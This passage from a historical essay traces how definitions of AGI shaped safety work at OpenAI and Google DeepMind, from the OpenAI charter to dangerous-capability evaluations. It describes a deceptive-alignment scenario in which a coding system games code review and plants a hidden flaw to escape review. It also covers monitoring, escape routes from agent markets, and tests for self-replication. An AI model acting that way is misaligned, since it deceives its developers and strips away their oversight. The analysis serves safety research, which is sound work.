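The success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, explains much of the change. Karnofsky reported in 2016 that the best error rate in an image-recognition contest had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Researchers now had systems capable enough that their failures were worth studying, and Christiano's idea of prosaic AGI was plausible largely because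 those systems were improving quickly.

The idea of transformative AI seems to have had little influence on the choice of problems. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy listed technical challenges such as preventing systems from taking control of their rewards, limiting their impact on the world and helping them handle unfamiliar data. These resemble three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues published the next month. The problems concern how learning systems fail, and would make sense whether or not AI ever caused a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

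Technology can't explain why researchers with access to the same systems disagreed. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* accepted that future AGI might share many qualities with existing machine learning. Yet MIRI did relatively little work on this agenda, its second, and some of its researchers still believed that safe AGI would require a deeper theory of intelligence. Christiano thought it might not, and worked on human feedback and amplification. Their different expectations of how people would build AGI probably affected what they studied, although their skills and earlier work must have mattered too.

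Drexler's proposal is a more direct test, because he changed the description of general intelligence while the technology stayed the same. The new description clearly changed which risks he put first, but it had less effect on Ngo, who thought services might well replace people in most difficult jobs before anyone built a superhuman agent. Ngo still wanted technical researchers to concentrate on agents, because he thought people would eventually build them and that they were more likely to cause a catastrophe.

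## OpenAI's charter and economically valuable work, from 2018

In April 2018, nine months before Drexler's report, OpenAI published a charter explaining how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It also contains a safety promise that depends on how close anyone is to building such systems.

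### What the definition requires

The charter does not explain the terms in this definition, so each is open to interpretation. The plural "systems" allows many separate programs to meet the definition together, as they could meet Nilsson's employment test.

"Highly autonomous" seems to exclude tools that need constant direction, but it is unclear how much direction is too much. A program might draft a contract by itself but still need a lawyer to decide whether the client needs one and to check the draft. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, replaced the phrase with "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*. A factory robot that repeats one movement is automated but hardly autonomous. The difference matters for safety because a system that chooses its own steps has more opportunities to do something its operators did not intend.

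"Outperform" could mean working better, faster or more cheaply, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best in their field. The AI Impacts surveys were more specific, since they required machines to be both better and cheaper.

The word "most" is the hardest part of the charter's definition to apply, because the charter does not specify what to count. If AI outperformed people at every office job but at no manual or caring job, it would be unclear whether it outperformed them at "most economically valuable work".

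| Jobs | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | $90,000 | $3.6 million | Yes |
| Manual and caring | 60 | $40,000 | $2.4 million | No |

Office workers earn 60 percent of all pay but make up only 40 percent of workers, so these systems are AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to headcount. The phrase "economically valuable" slightly favours the wage reading, since pay is a common measure of work's market value.

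AI also affects wages. If competition from AI cut office pay to $50,000, office workers would earn $2 million of the $4.4 million total, or about 45 percent. The same systems would then fail the wage measure too, even though they were no worse at the work. Karnofsky had avoided both problems in 2016 by fixing the date and accepting either most full-time jobs or more than half of total wages. Neither measure includes unpaid work, so looking after an elderly parent counts only if someone pays for it.

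The charter discusses uses of AI that harm humanity or concentrate power, and a race between developers. It doesn't mention unemployment, even though it defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The definition therefore seems to have had little influence on which risks OpenAI chose to write about. OpenAI also didn't always use this definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on its website in 2024, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work.

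### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised in the charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

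The definition could determine whether the trigger applies. In the imaginary economy, a forecaster might give a rival a 70 percent chance of meeting the definition within two years if work is measured by wages, but a 30 percent chance if it is measured by headcount. OpenAI would have to help the rival under the wage measure but not under the headcount measure.

The charter names nobody to judge whether a competitor has good values, takes safety seriously and is about to build AGI first, so in practice OpenAI would decide. If it found that all three conditions held, it would have to give up its own chance of winning, which gives it a strong financial reason to find that one does not. In a close race, it could also sincerely believe that it would get there first, and then it would have no obligation to its rivals. The promise does not cover the period after AGI exists, which some people claimed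 in September 2026 had already begun.

OpenAI had sensible reasons to keep the terms of its promise loose. In 2018 nobody knew which projects would exist or what help they would need, and a rigid rule might have obliged OpenAI to assist a reckless one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, mentions the promise and a limit on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives, though the promise affects incentives only if people expect the company to keep it.

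As of late 2026, there is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked the promise or formally withdrawn it. The clause was still in the charter in June 2026. In April 2026, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them repeats the promise. Instead, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

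This new statement covers more partners but commits OpenAI to much less, because it sets no condition that would trigger it and does not require the company to stop competing. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed, but he did not say what had happened to the older promise. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) names the five principles as the guide to its work, so they may have replaced the charter in practice.

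OpenAI has changed other statements of its purpose. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business.

In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman suggested another way to avoid a dangerous race. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Companies would not have to admit that a rival was winning, but they would need to agree on how to measure capability.

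### The safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's mission centres on AGI, but in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) the company explained that the team chose superintelligence instead "to stress a much higher capability level". The team was unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it aimed at the harder target.

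The team expected learning from human feedback to fail once systems became too intelligent for people to judge. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align more capable systems. This required three kinds of work:

1. Train the system with the help of other AI systems that evaluate tasks too difficult for people to judge, and study how it behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise.
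2. Search automatically for harmful behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's internal workings.
3. Deliberately train misaligned models and check that these methods detect the worst of them.

The team's first milestone was a machine that could do one particular job, but they chose that job because it would help with alignment, regardless of its market value.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the next four years. According to one person familiar with the team, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the company never explained how to calculate this. It might have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Because the pledge covered only computing power already secured, it would become a smaller share of the company's resources as OpenAI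 acquired more chips.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. The team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

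Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined other board members in dismissing Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short from the start.

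None of these people blamed the definition of AGI or the choice of superintelligence as a target. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by describing an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. It is plausible that a team working on distant systems was easier to deprive of chips than a team needed for the next product, but nobody at OpenAI gave this as the reason.

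In July 2024, after the team had disbanded, OpenAI told five US senators that it would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The scope of the pledge seems to have widened, however. In the original announcement, OpenAI had promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", although it expected other teams to contribute. Under the broader wording, it could also count work on the safety of its existing products.

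Another team, AGI Readiness, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He had advised OpenAI's executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He concluded that neither was ready, nor was any other leading AI company, and he thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage explains that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and that he had already given the company much of his advice.

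Brundage also called AGI "an overloaded phrase" that encourages people to think a system either is AGI or isn't. By "ready for AGI" he meant ready to develop, use and govern increasingly capable systems, and his team had been working on a scale of levels. So although the team had AGI in its name, it was not preparing for the charter's single threshold.

Some of the team's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had created in September 2024 to promote its AGI mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up this team too in early 2026. It moved the seven employees elsewhere and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist".

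OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and that its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree that separate senior staff are now responsible for subjects such as biological risks and cyberattacks. The dispute is over whether a team still exists.

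The reorganisations might mean that OpenAI was giving safety less priority. They might also have put safety researchers closer to the people building the models, which would help if the research leaders listened to them. AGI had become less prominent in the teams' names and goals, but staff departures and commercial pressure explain this at least as well as doubts about the definition do.

### GDPval

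OpenAI came closest to measuring economically valuable work with GDPval, a set of test tasks that it released in September 2025. Its researchers started with the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. From these they chose 44 occupations that involve mainly computer work and account for large amounts of total pay, such as lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Wages are also the measure by which the AI systems in the imaginary economy count as AGI.

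Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then judged whether an AI system's work was better than, worse than or about as good as a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

The first published results covered 220 of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

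Even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that a system meets the charter's definition, because the percentages include ties with experts and the charter requires outperforming humans. A person chose each task, wrote the instructions and supplied the files, so the score is poor evidence that a system can work autonomously. The systems had one attempt at each task, whereas much office work involves finding out what a client wants and revising drafts after the client complains. GDPval leaves out manual work, which employs many people. An average can also hide rare but serious mistakes, such as an invented court case, which may matter more to a law firm than several well-written briefs.

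GDPval has little direct connection with safety research. A system could write excellent reports and still resist correction or help someone make a weapon. OpenAI released GDPval seven years after the charter, when it had already disbanded its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

### The case against economic value as a goal

In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use OpenAI's definition as an example of how researchers come to pursue badly chosen goals. They describe six "traps" that they think the focus on AGI makes worse:

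- Illusion of Consensus: people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging Bad Science: vague concepts lead to poorly designed experiments and to claims that nobody can refute.
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: researchers treat political or ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Goal Lottery: people adopt a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, without good scientific, engineering or social reasons for it.
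- Generality Debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized Exclusion: the people who set the goals leave out affected communities and experts from other fields.

The charter's definition illustrates the Goal Lottery because producing economic value brings large rewards, whether or not it is the best goal for AI researchers. A system that cut a bank's costs could count for more than one that helped people who care for relatives without pay. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also contrast the charter with a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI even more narrowly, by profits. They make a similar complaint about researchers competing for top scores on popular tests, because these scores bring money and prestige but often reflect real use poorly. GDPval could become another such test, although its tasks are closer to real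 work than those in most tests.

OpenAI says that it will try to build AGI, so its engineers are aiming at the charter's economic threshold, even if the charter uses that threshold only to identify AGI and the goal is for AGI to benefit everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues assert that the economic definition helps guide those engineers, but they do not identify a decision that another definition would have changed.

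*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that uncertainty about what AGI is and when it will arrive helps attract investment, because investors can't easily tell whether a promise of AGI has failed. A company with a narrowly defined product, such as insulin, would find it harder to recover from failure. The charter's definition is less vague than "generally smarter than humans", since people can at least try to measure paid work, but it is loose enough that OpenAI could defend either calling a given system AGI or denying that it is.

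In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an objection that concerns safety more directly. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise it, engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which depend on what the product is for. A lift, for instance, has a maximum load, so engineers can test it with that load and somewhat more. If a developer advertises a system as able to learn and act in any environment, engineers have no limited set of conditions in which to test it. Gebru and Torres therefore urged researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks.

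This objection is strongest against Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The charter's definition is narrower, but it still includes thousands of occupations, and nobody could test a system in every situation that might come up in them. Testers could instead start from possible harms and check whether a system can help someone make a weapon, or whether it resists being switched off, whatever job it is doing. Such tests can reveal dangers, but passing them does not show that a system is safe in every situation.

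In his 2026 principles, Altman proposes releasing systems gradually so that society can adapt to each level of ability before the next. He accepts that their behaviour will become harder to predict, and he would start cautiously and relax restrictions as evidence accumulates. This should work for harms that people notice early and can reverse, but it is much less reassuring for harms that are irreversible the first time they happen. Altman also says that gradual release cannot be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

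Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether researchers could avoid the traps by improving the definition of AGI instead of abandoning the goal. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and concede that a future account of AGI might avoid these problems. They would still prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals. They argue that even with a careful definition, the words "general" and "intelligence" let people attach their own hopes and fears to AGI and use these to demand more money and power. OpenAI's safety teams could have followed this advice without changing much, because they had already chosen more specific targets than the one in the charter.

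## Levels of AGI and the safety plans built on them, 2023–2025

OpenAI's charter describes a single threshold for AGI. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers made a less definite claim about OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) reports that they had six months' access to an unrestricted version of the model, which they were working to add to the Bing search engine. Schreiner's *Artificial General Intelligence* says they took AGI to mean a system at the human level and described GPT-4 as only a first step towards more general systems. The word "sparks" let them make a striking claim without saying that GPT-4 met their definition.

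In the same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI. They considered generality most important, and these models could discuss a wide range of subjects in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was essential, but replied that a system must also perform its tasks well. A model that can write code but often gets it wrong is broad but unreliable. The two sides mostly agreed about what the models could do, so further testing would not have settled the dispute.

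### How the levels work

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. They compared it to the standard levels of driving automation, which help people discuss progress and policy on self-driving cars.

"Levels of AGI" reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that a good one should judge what a system can do, regardless of whether it works like a human mind or whether anyone uses it. If AGI meant replacing a certain share of workers, its arrival would depend partly on laws and customs. Defining AGI by ability is useful for safety because developers can test a system's abilities before releasing it, but can count the jobs it has replaced only afterwards.

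The table gives the levels with some of the examples that Morris and colleagues chose in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculators | People doing small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
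| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A program that translates Korean better than 99 percent of all adults might still be worse than most Korean translators, since few people know any Korean. A general system has to perform at a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to be rated at that level. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, so they counted as Emerging AGI.

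The word "most" is ambiguous in this scale, as it is in OpenAI's charter. Suppose a system takes 100 tests. It reaches the 99th percentile on 40, the 90th on 20 and the 50th on 32, and does only as well as an unskilled person on the other 8. It has performed at the Expert level or better on 60 tests and at the Competent level or better on 92. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means 90 percent, and an Emerging AGI if it means 95 percent.

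Morris and colleagues chose not to set a figure, though they expected it to be very high. They also did not provide the tests, which they thought should come from many disciplines and organisations and be updated with new tasks over time. The percentiles therefore make the scale look more precise than it is.

The scale helps explain earlier disputes about whether AGI exists, because people who disagree may be thinking of systems three levels apart. Morris and colleagues placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's and Suleyman's at Competent, and OpenAI's at Virtuoso.

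Researchers took up the scale mainly in work on measuring or building capable systems, which doesn't show that the levels changed safety research. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, calls the scale a first step towards measuring progress precisely. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses it to plot a route from Emerging to Expert AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) draws on six principles for such a scale but defines three levels of its own.

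### Risks, autonomy and degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues also wanted the levels to help people assess risks. They expected the dangers of systems below the Expert level to come mostly from careless or malicious use. Expert-level systems would make fewer errors but might put many people out of work. The most extreme risks would probably appear at the Virtuoso level and above, where a system that outperformed its operators at many tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. Morris and colleagues offered this as a starting point and called for a fuller analysis.

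An overall level can also hide a dangerous combination of abilities. "Levels of AGI" warned that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning. If that system were poor at most other tasks, it would still rank only as Emerging.

They rated autonomy separately, because the people who deploy a system decide how much to let it do alone.

| Autonomy level | How people use the system | Examples of new risks |
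|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | They do everything themselves | None |
| 1: Tool | They control the task and automate minor parts | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | They ask it to do substantial work | Excessive trust, manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | They share goals and tasks with it as an equal | Emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | They guide it while it takes the lead | Mass job losses |
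| 5: Agent | They leave it to act alone | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A developer could build a Virtuoso AGI and still offer it only as a consultant. Separating autonomy from capability therefore gives developers a way to reduce risk besides limiting a system's abilities. OpenAI's charter doesn't allow for this separation, because it counts only highly autonomous systems as AGI.

The table covers breadth in much less detail, with only two columns for it. A program that plays only Go and a car that can steer, plan a route and obey traffic laws both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that predicting a system's effects requires knowing the degree. Their levels above zero are a single task, a group of closely related tasks, several different domains, most domains of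 human thought, and all of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy, the complexity of a system's goals, and its "efficacy", meaning how much it can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade for generality, but graded Claude higher on the other three measures because it could operate a computer and carry out longer sequences of actions. Waymo's driverless car was less general than either chatbot, but it got the highest grades for autonomy and efficacy because it drives itself and can collide with things.

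Generality is a poor guide to how much damage a system can do by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to judge where harm might occur. A narrow system is likely to cause problems in one sector, whose regulator can deal with them, while a general one may cause problems in several sectors at once. Their levels would be no easier to apply than Morris and colleagues', because somebody still has to decide what counts as a domain and when a system has mastered most domains. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) does not include breadth among the five qualities it uses to evaluate agents.

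### The April 2025 safety plan

Google DeepMind's safety plan is the clearest documented case of a published definition of AGI helping to set a safety agenda. Shah and colleagues adopted Level 4 from Morris and colleagues' scale and renamed it "Exceptional". They noted that Morris and colleagues had said many of the most severe risks would probably emerge at this level. Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers, so the company's researchers were partly reusing their own idea.

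Shah and colleagues concentrated on harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. Developers of most technologies can release a product, watch for problems and fix them, but they can't do this when the harm is irreversible. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation before they tested a bomb. But precautions based on little evidence may be useless or even harmful. Shah and colleagues compromised by working on risks that could arise from foreseeable improvements in AI and deferring more speculative ones.

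They divided the risks into four areas, depending largely on who intends the harm, if anyone does:

- Misuse: a user deliberately causes harm, for example by having an AI system help with a cyberattack.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that it did not know needed repair.
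- Structural risks: nobody intends the harm, as when people gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI systems.

Shah and colleagues left the handling of mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. Developers can keep AI away from decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, check its actions before it carries them out, and release it in stages. They acknowledged that severe mistakes were more plausible in military uses, where competition might lead people to deploy AI despite the danger, and in the development of harmful new technologies.

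They also left out structural risks, which a developer cannot solve alone. Neither exclusion follows from choosing Level 4. If anything, Morris and colleagues' scale is a reason to include structural risks, since they linked risks of this kind, such as mass unemployment, to the level just below.

The plan for misuse is to test models for dangerous capabilities, for which Google DeepMind has its own thresholds, and then to restrict access, monitor use and protect the models from theft. For misalignment, developers first try to train a model to pursue the goals they intend, using other AI systems to point out flaws that human judges would miss. In case this fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who may be disloyal.

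The danger that worried Shah and colleagues most was "deceptive alignment", in which a system hides a goal that its developers would reject. They illustrate it with a system that writes software:

1. Developers reward the system whenever they accept one of its changes to the code.
2. It learns to pursue accepted changes instead of good code, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice.
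3. The developers are pleased with its work, so they give it more permissions and supervise it less.
4. It submits a change with a hidden weakness, which later lets it add code without any review.

Shah and colleagues thought future systems would very likely be able to plan like this, and noted that systems already often exploited flawed rewards. They were much less sure that a system would acquire a lasting goal of its own, rating this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. A system far below the 99th percentile at most tasks could follow the same four steps if it were good enough at programming.

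### What followed from choosing Level 4

Shah and colleagues attribute part of the plan's scope to Level 4, but they add that the risks do not all begin at a single level and that they use Level 4 "for illustrative purposes". They give reasons for each decision, which makes it possible to estimate how much the level contributed.

| Decision | Main reason | Does it follow from Level 4? |
|---|---|---|
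| Exclude mistakes | Ordinary safety engineering should prevent most severe ones | No |
| Exclude structural risks | They need new norms or institutions | No |
| Prefer methods that suit existing systems | Powerful AI may arrive by 2030 and use similar technology | Only in saying what may arrive |
| Defer goal drift | Existing systems learn too little while in use | No |
| Defer new risks from superintelligence | Its abilities are unknown, and earlier systems should give warning | Partly |

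Goal drift is the possibility that a system will learn so much while in use that its goals change. Shah and colleagues deferred the problem because the models of early 2025 seemed far less able than people to learn this way. Soares and Fallenstein's example of an agent told to make diamonds raises a related problem.

This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the definition Shah and colleagues chose. A Level 4 system has to match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. If a system could learn that well, its goals might well drift. Shah and colleagues therefore relied on a forecast about how the technology would develop, although a strict reading of Level 4 would have given them a reason to include the problem.

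The focus on Level 4 does more to explain the exclusion of superintelligence, which is by definition above that level. But "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" does not treat Level 4 as a strict upper limit. It finds no reason for progress to stop at human ability, and it calls for methods of supervision that would still work on systems moderately more capable than their supervisors. It leaves anything far beyond that for later because of an assumption it calls "approximate continuity".

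Under this assumption, AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly without a similarly large increase in inputs such as computing power, data and research. Developers should then see each new danger coming. Shah and colleagues thought they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem if chatbots instead turned in a single step into systems that could do all economically useful work.

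Their evidence was that average scores across many tests had tended to rise fairly smoothly as developers used more computing power. They found only a few cases where a model's score on a single task jumped from chance to above 90 percent. In two of these, involving GPT-3 and GPT-4, the developers had used about ten times as much computing power as before. This is reasonable evidence against sudden jumps in general ability, although a jump in one dangerous skill could still matter.

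Continuous progress could also leave people little time to react. Shah and colleagues thought that AI might speed up AI research so much that years of progress took place in months, even though progress would still be smooth relative to the research done. They proposed using AI to speed up safety research too. They admitted that this depends on the first line of defence, because a misaligned system kept under control may cause no disaster but still do poor or dishonest research.

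Shah and colleagues also used Level 4 to define the AI that might arrive by 2030. However, most of the forecasts they cited were about other milestones, such as transformative AI, high-level machine intelligence or a demanding version of Turing's test. They acknowledged the differences and concluded only that a wide range of dates was plausible. The precise definition was of limited use here because few people had forecast when AI would meet it.

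The definition mainly affected the upper limit of what Shah and colleagues' plan covered. They could have kept nearly all of the plan if they had chosen the Expert level instead, but choosing Level 5 would have required them to include the risks of superintelligence or find another reason to defer them.

### Patchwork AGI

Shah and colleagues' approach to misuse assumed that dangerous abilities would appear in advanced models built by a few developers, who could add safeguards. They noted that the approach could fail if such abilities instead arose from many simple components working together, because a criminal could rebuild one component without its safeguards. They cited Drexler's idea of AI services as an example.

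In December 2025, another group at Google DeepMind made that possibility its main subject. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general ability may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI. They define AGI fairly conventionally, as a system that can do any task people routinely do, but they expect to find that ability in a network rather than in a single agent.

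Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group can produce:

1. Agent A divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

By cooperating, the group can analyse a company's finances, which none of its members can do alone, but it still does only one kind of task. A patchwork AGI would need to form such groups for almost any task, finding suitable agents as it went.

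Tomašev and colleagues expect this partly because a company has little reason to pay for the most powerful model if a cheaper, specialised one is good enough. They also pointed out that most models in 2025 could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. The cost argument still applies, but the second argument has since weakened because the best models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

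People might not notice that a patchwork AGI had arrived. A developer can test a single model against a threshold, but a network may have no one system to test and no one responsible for testing it. Skills could accumulate gradually as agents joined, or a better coordinating program could suddenly make existing agents far more capable together. Human workers might also fill some gaps, making it harder to tell how much the machines could do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking whether groups of agents regularly solve problems that no member can solve alone, and across how many fields.

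Their proposed research differs greatly from the April plan. They want agents to trade services in controlled markets with four layers of protection: the rules of the market, safety requirements for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and a good reputation would give it access to more work. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Tamper-proof records would help auditors trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents.

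Prices could also discourage behaviour that harms the group. If an agent fills a shared database with material that is 95 percent redundant, searching becomes slower and less accurate for all the others, so the market could charge a high fee for this and a low one for adding something new and accurate. Automatic "circuit breakers" could slow or stop trading if activity surged. Monitors would map which agents worked together and look for any cluster that was becoming unusually powerful. They would keep some of their warning thresholds secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.

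Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe what agents send each other more easily than what happens inside one model. This is plausible inside a market built for the purpose and largely separate from the open internet and the real financial system. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market's economic value depends on affecting the real world. Every connection to that world is a possible escape route, and the agents might act too fast for people to check. The bigger difficulty is that a patchwork AGI could form among agents that never joined the market, so the proposal protects best against groups of agents whose owners have already agreed to supervision.

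The two Google DeepMind papers appeared eight months apart, when the available technology was broadly similar. Shah and colleagues mostly considered powerful individual models and concentrated on training, testing and controlling them. Tomašev and colleagues considered a network of agents and focused on economics and institutions, including many of the interactions that Shah and colleagues had set aside in April as structural risks. This difference is better evidence than the choice of Level 4 that a conception of AGI can shape a research agenda.

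The April plan may have influenced the December paper, which cites it as one of several other approaches. Sébastien Krier is an author of both. But Tomašev and others had proposed virtual economies for AI agents earlier in 2025, and they made market design the first layer of protection against patchwork AGI. They may have thought of the remedy before they settled on this description of the danger.

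## Dangerous capabilities as thresholds, from 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to assess AI systems without deciding how general they were, about six months before Morris and colleagues published their levels of AGI. It recommended testing systems for particular abilities that could help cause a disaster. The group's 21 members came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities and institutes. Within months, AI companies began to publish safety policies that took this approach, and governments later wrote similar ideas into law.

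### Testing for particular abilities

General-purpose models often acquire abilities that their developers neither intended nor expected. A company might train a model to write software and find that it can also break into computers. That ability is dangerous even if the model is very bad at bookkeeping, so people can worry about the model without calling it an AGI. Shevlane and colleagues cited Microsoft's "Sparks" paper on GPT-4, but only as evidence that general-purpose models were improving quickly.

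Generality still mattered to their argument. The European Union was then drafting a law with stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, but a model with dangerous abilities could cause harm even in a use that looked safe. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test the model itself as well as consider its use. They concentrated on harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states, and listed nine abilities that could contribute to them:

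- carrying out cyberattacks;
- deceiving people;
- persuading and manipulating people;
- gaining political influence;
- obtaining or building weapons;
- planning over long periods;
- building other AI systems;
- recognising its own situation, for example whether people are testing it;
- escaping control and running copies of itself.

The list still includes much of what people mean by general intelligence, because its entry on long-term planning covers making plans across many domains and adapting them to unfamiliar settings.

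Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would do so against its developer's wishes. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. A developer following this rule can add protections without first determining whether the model is aligned, which is helpful because alignment is harder to test. A model's answers in testing may indicate no objection to being shut down, even if it would resist when it had a real opportunity.

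Some of this testing had already begun. Before GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were widely released, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR had tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves. Shevlane and colleagues were therefore mostly organising and extending existing work.

### From a harm to a safeguard

A threshold connects a possible disaster to something a developer has promised to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the connection most explicitly. For biological and chemical weapons it works as follows:

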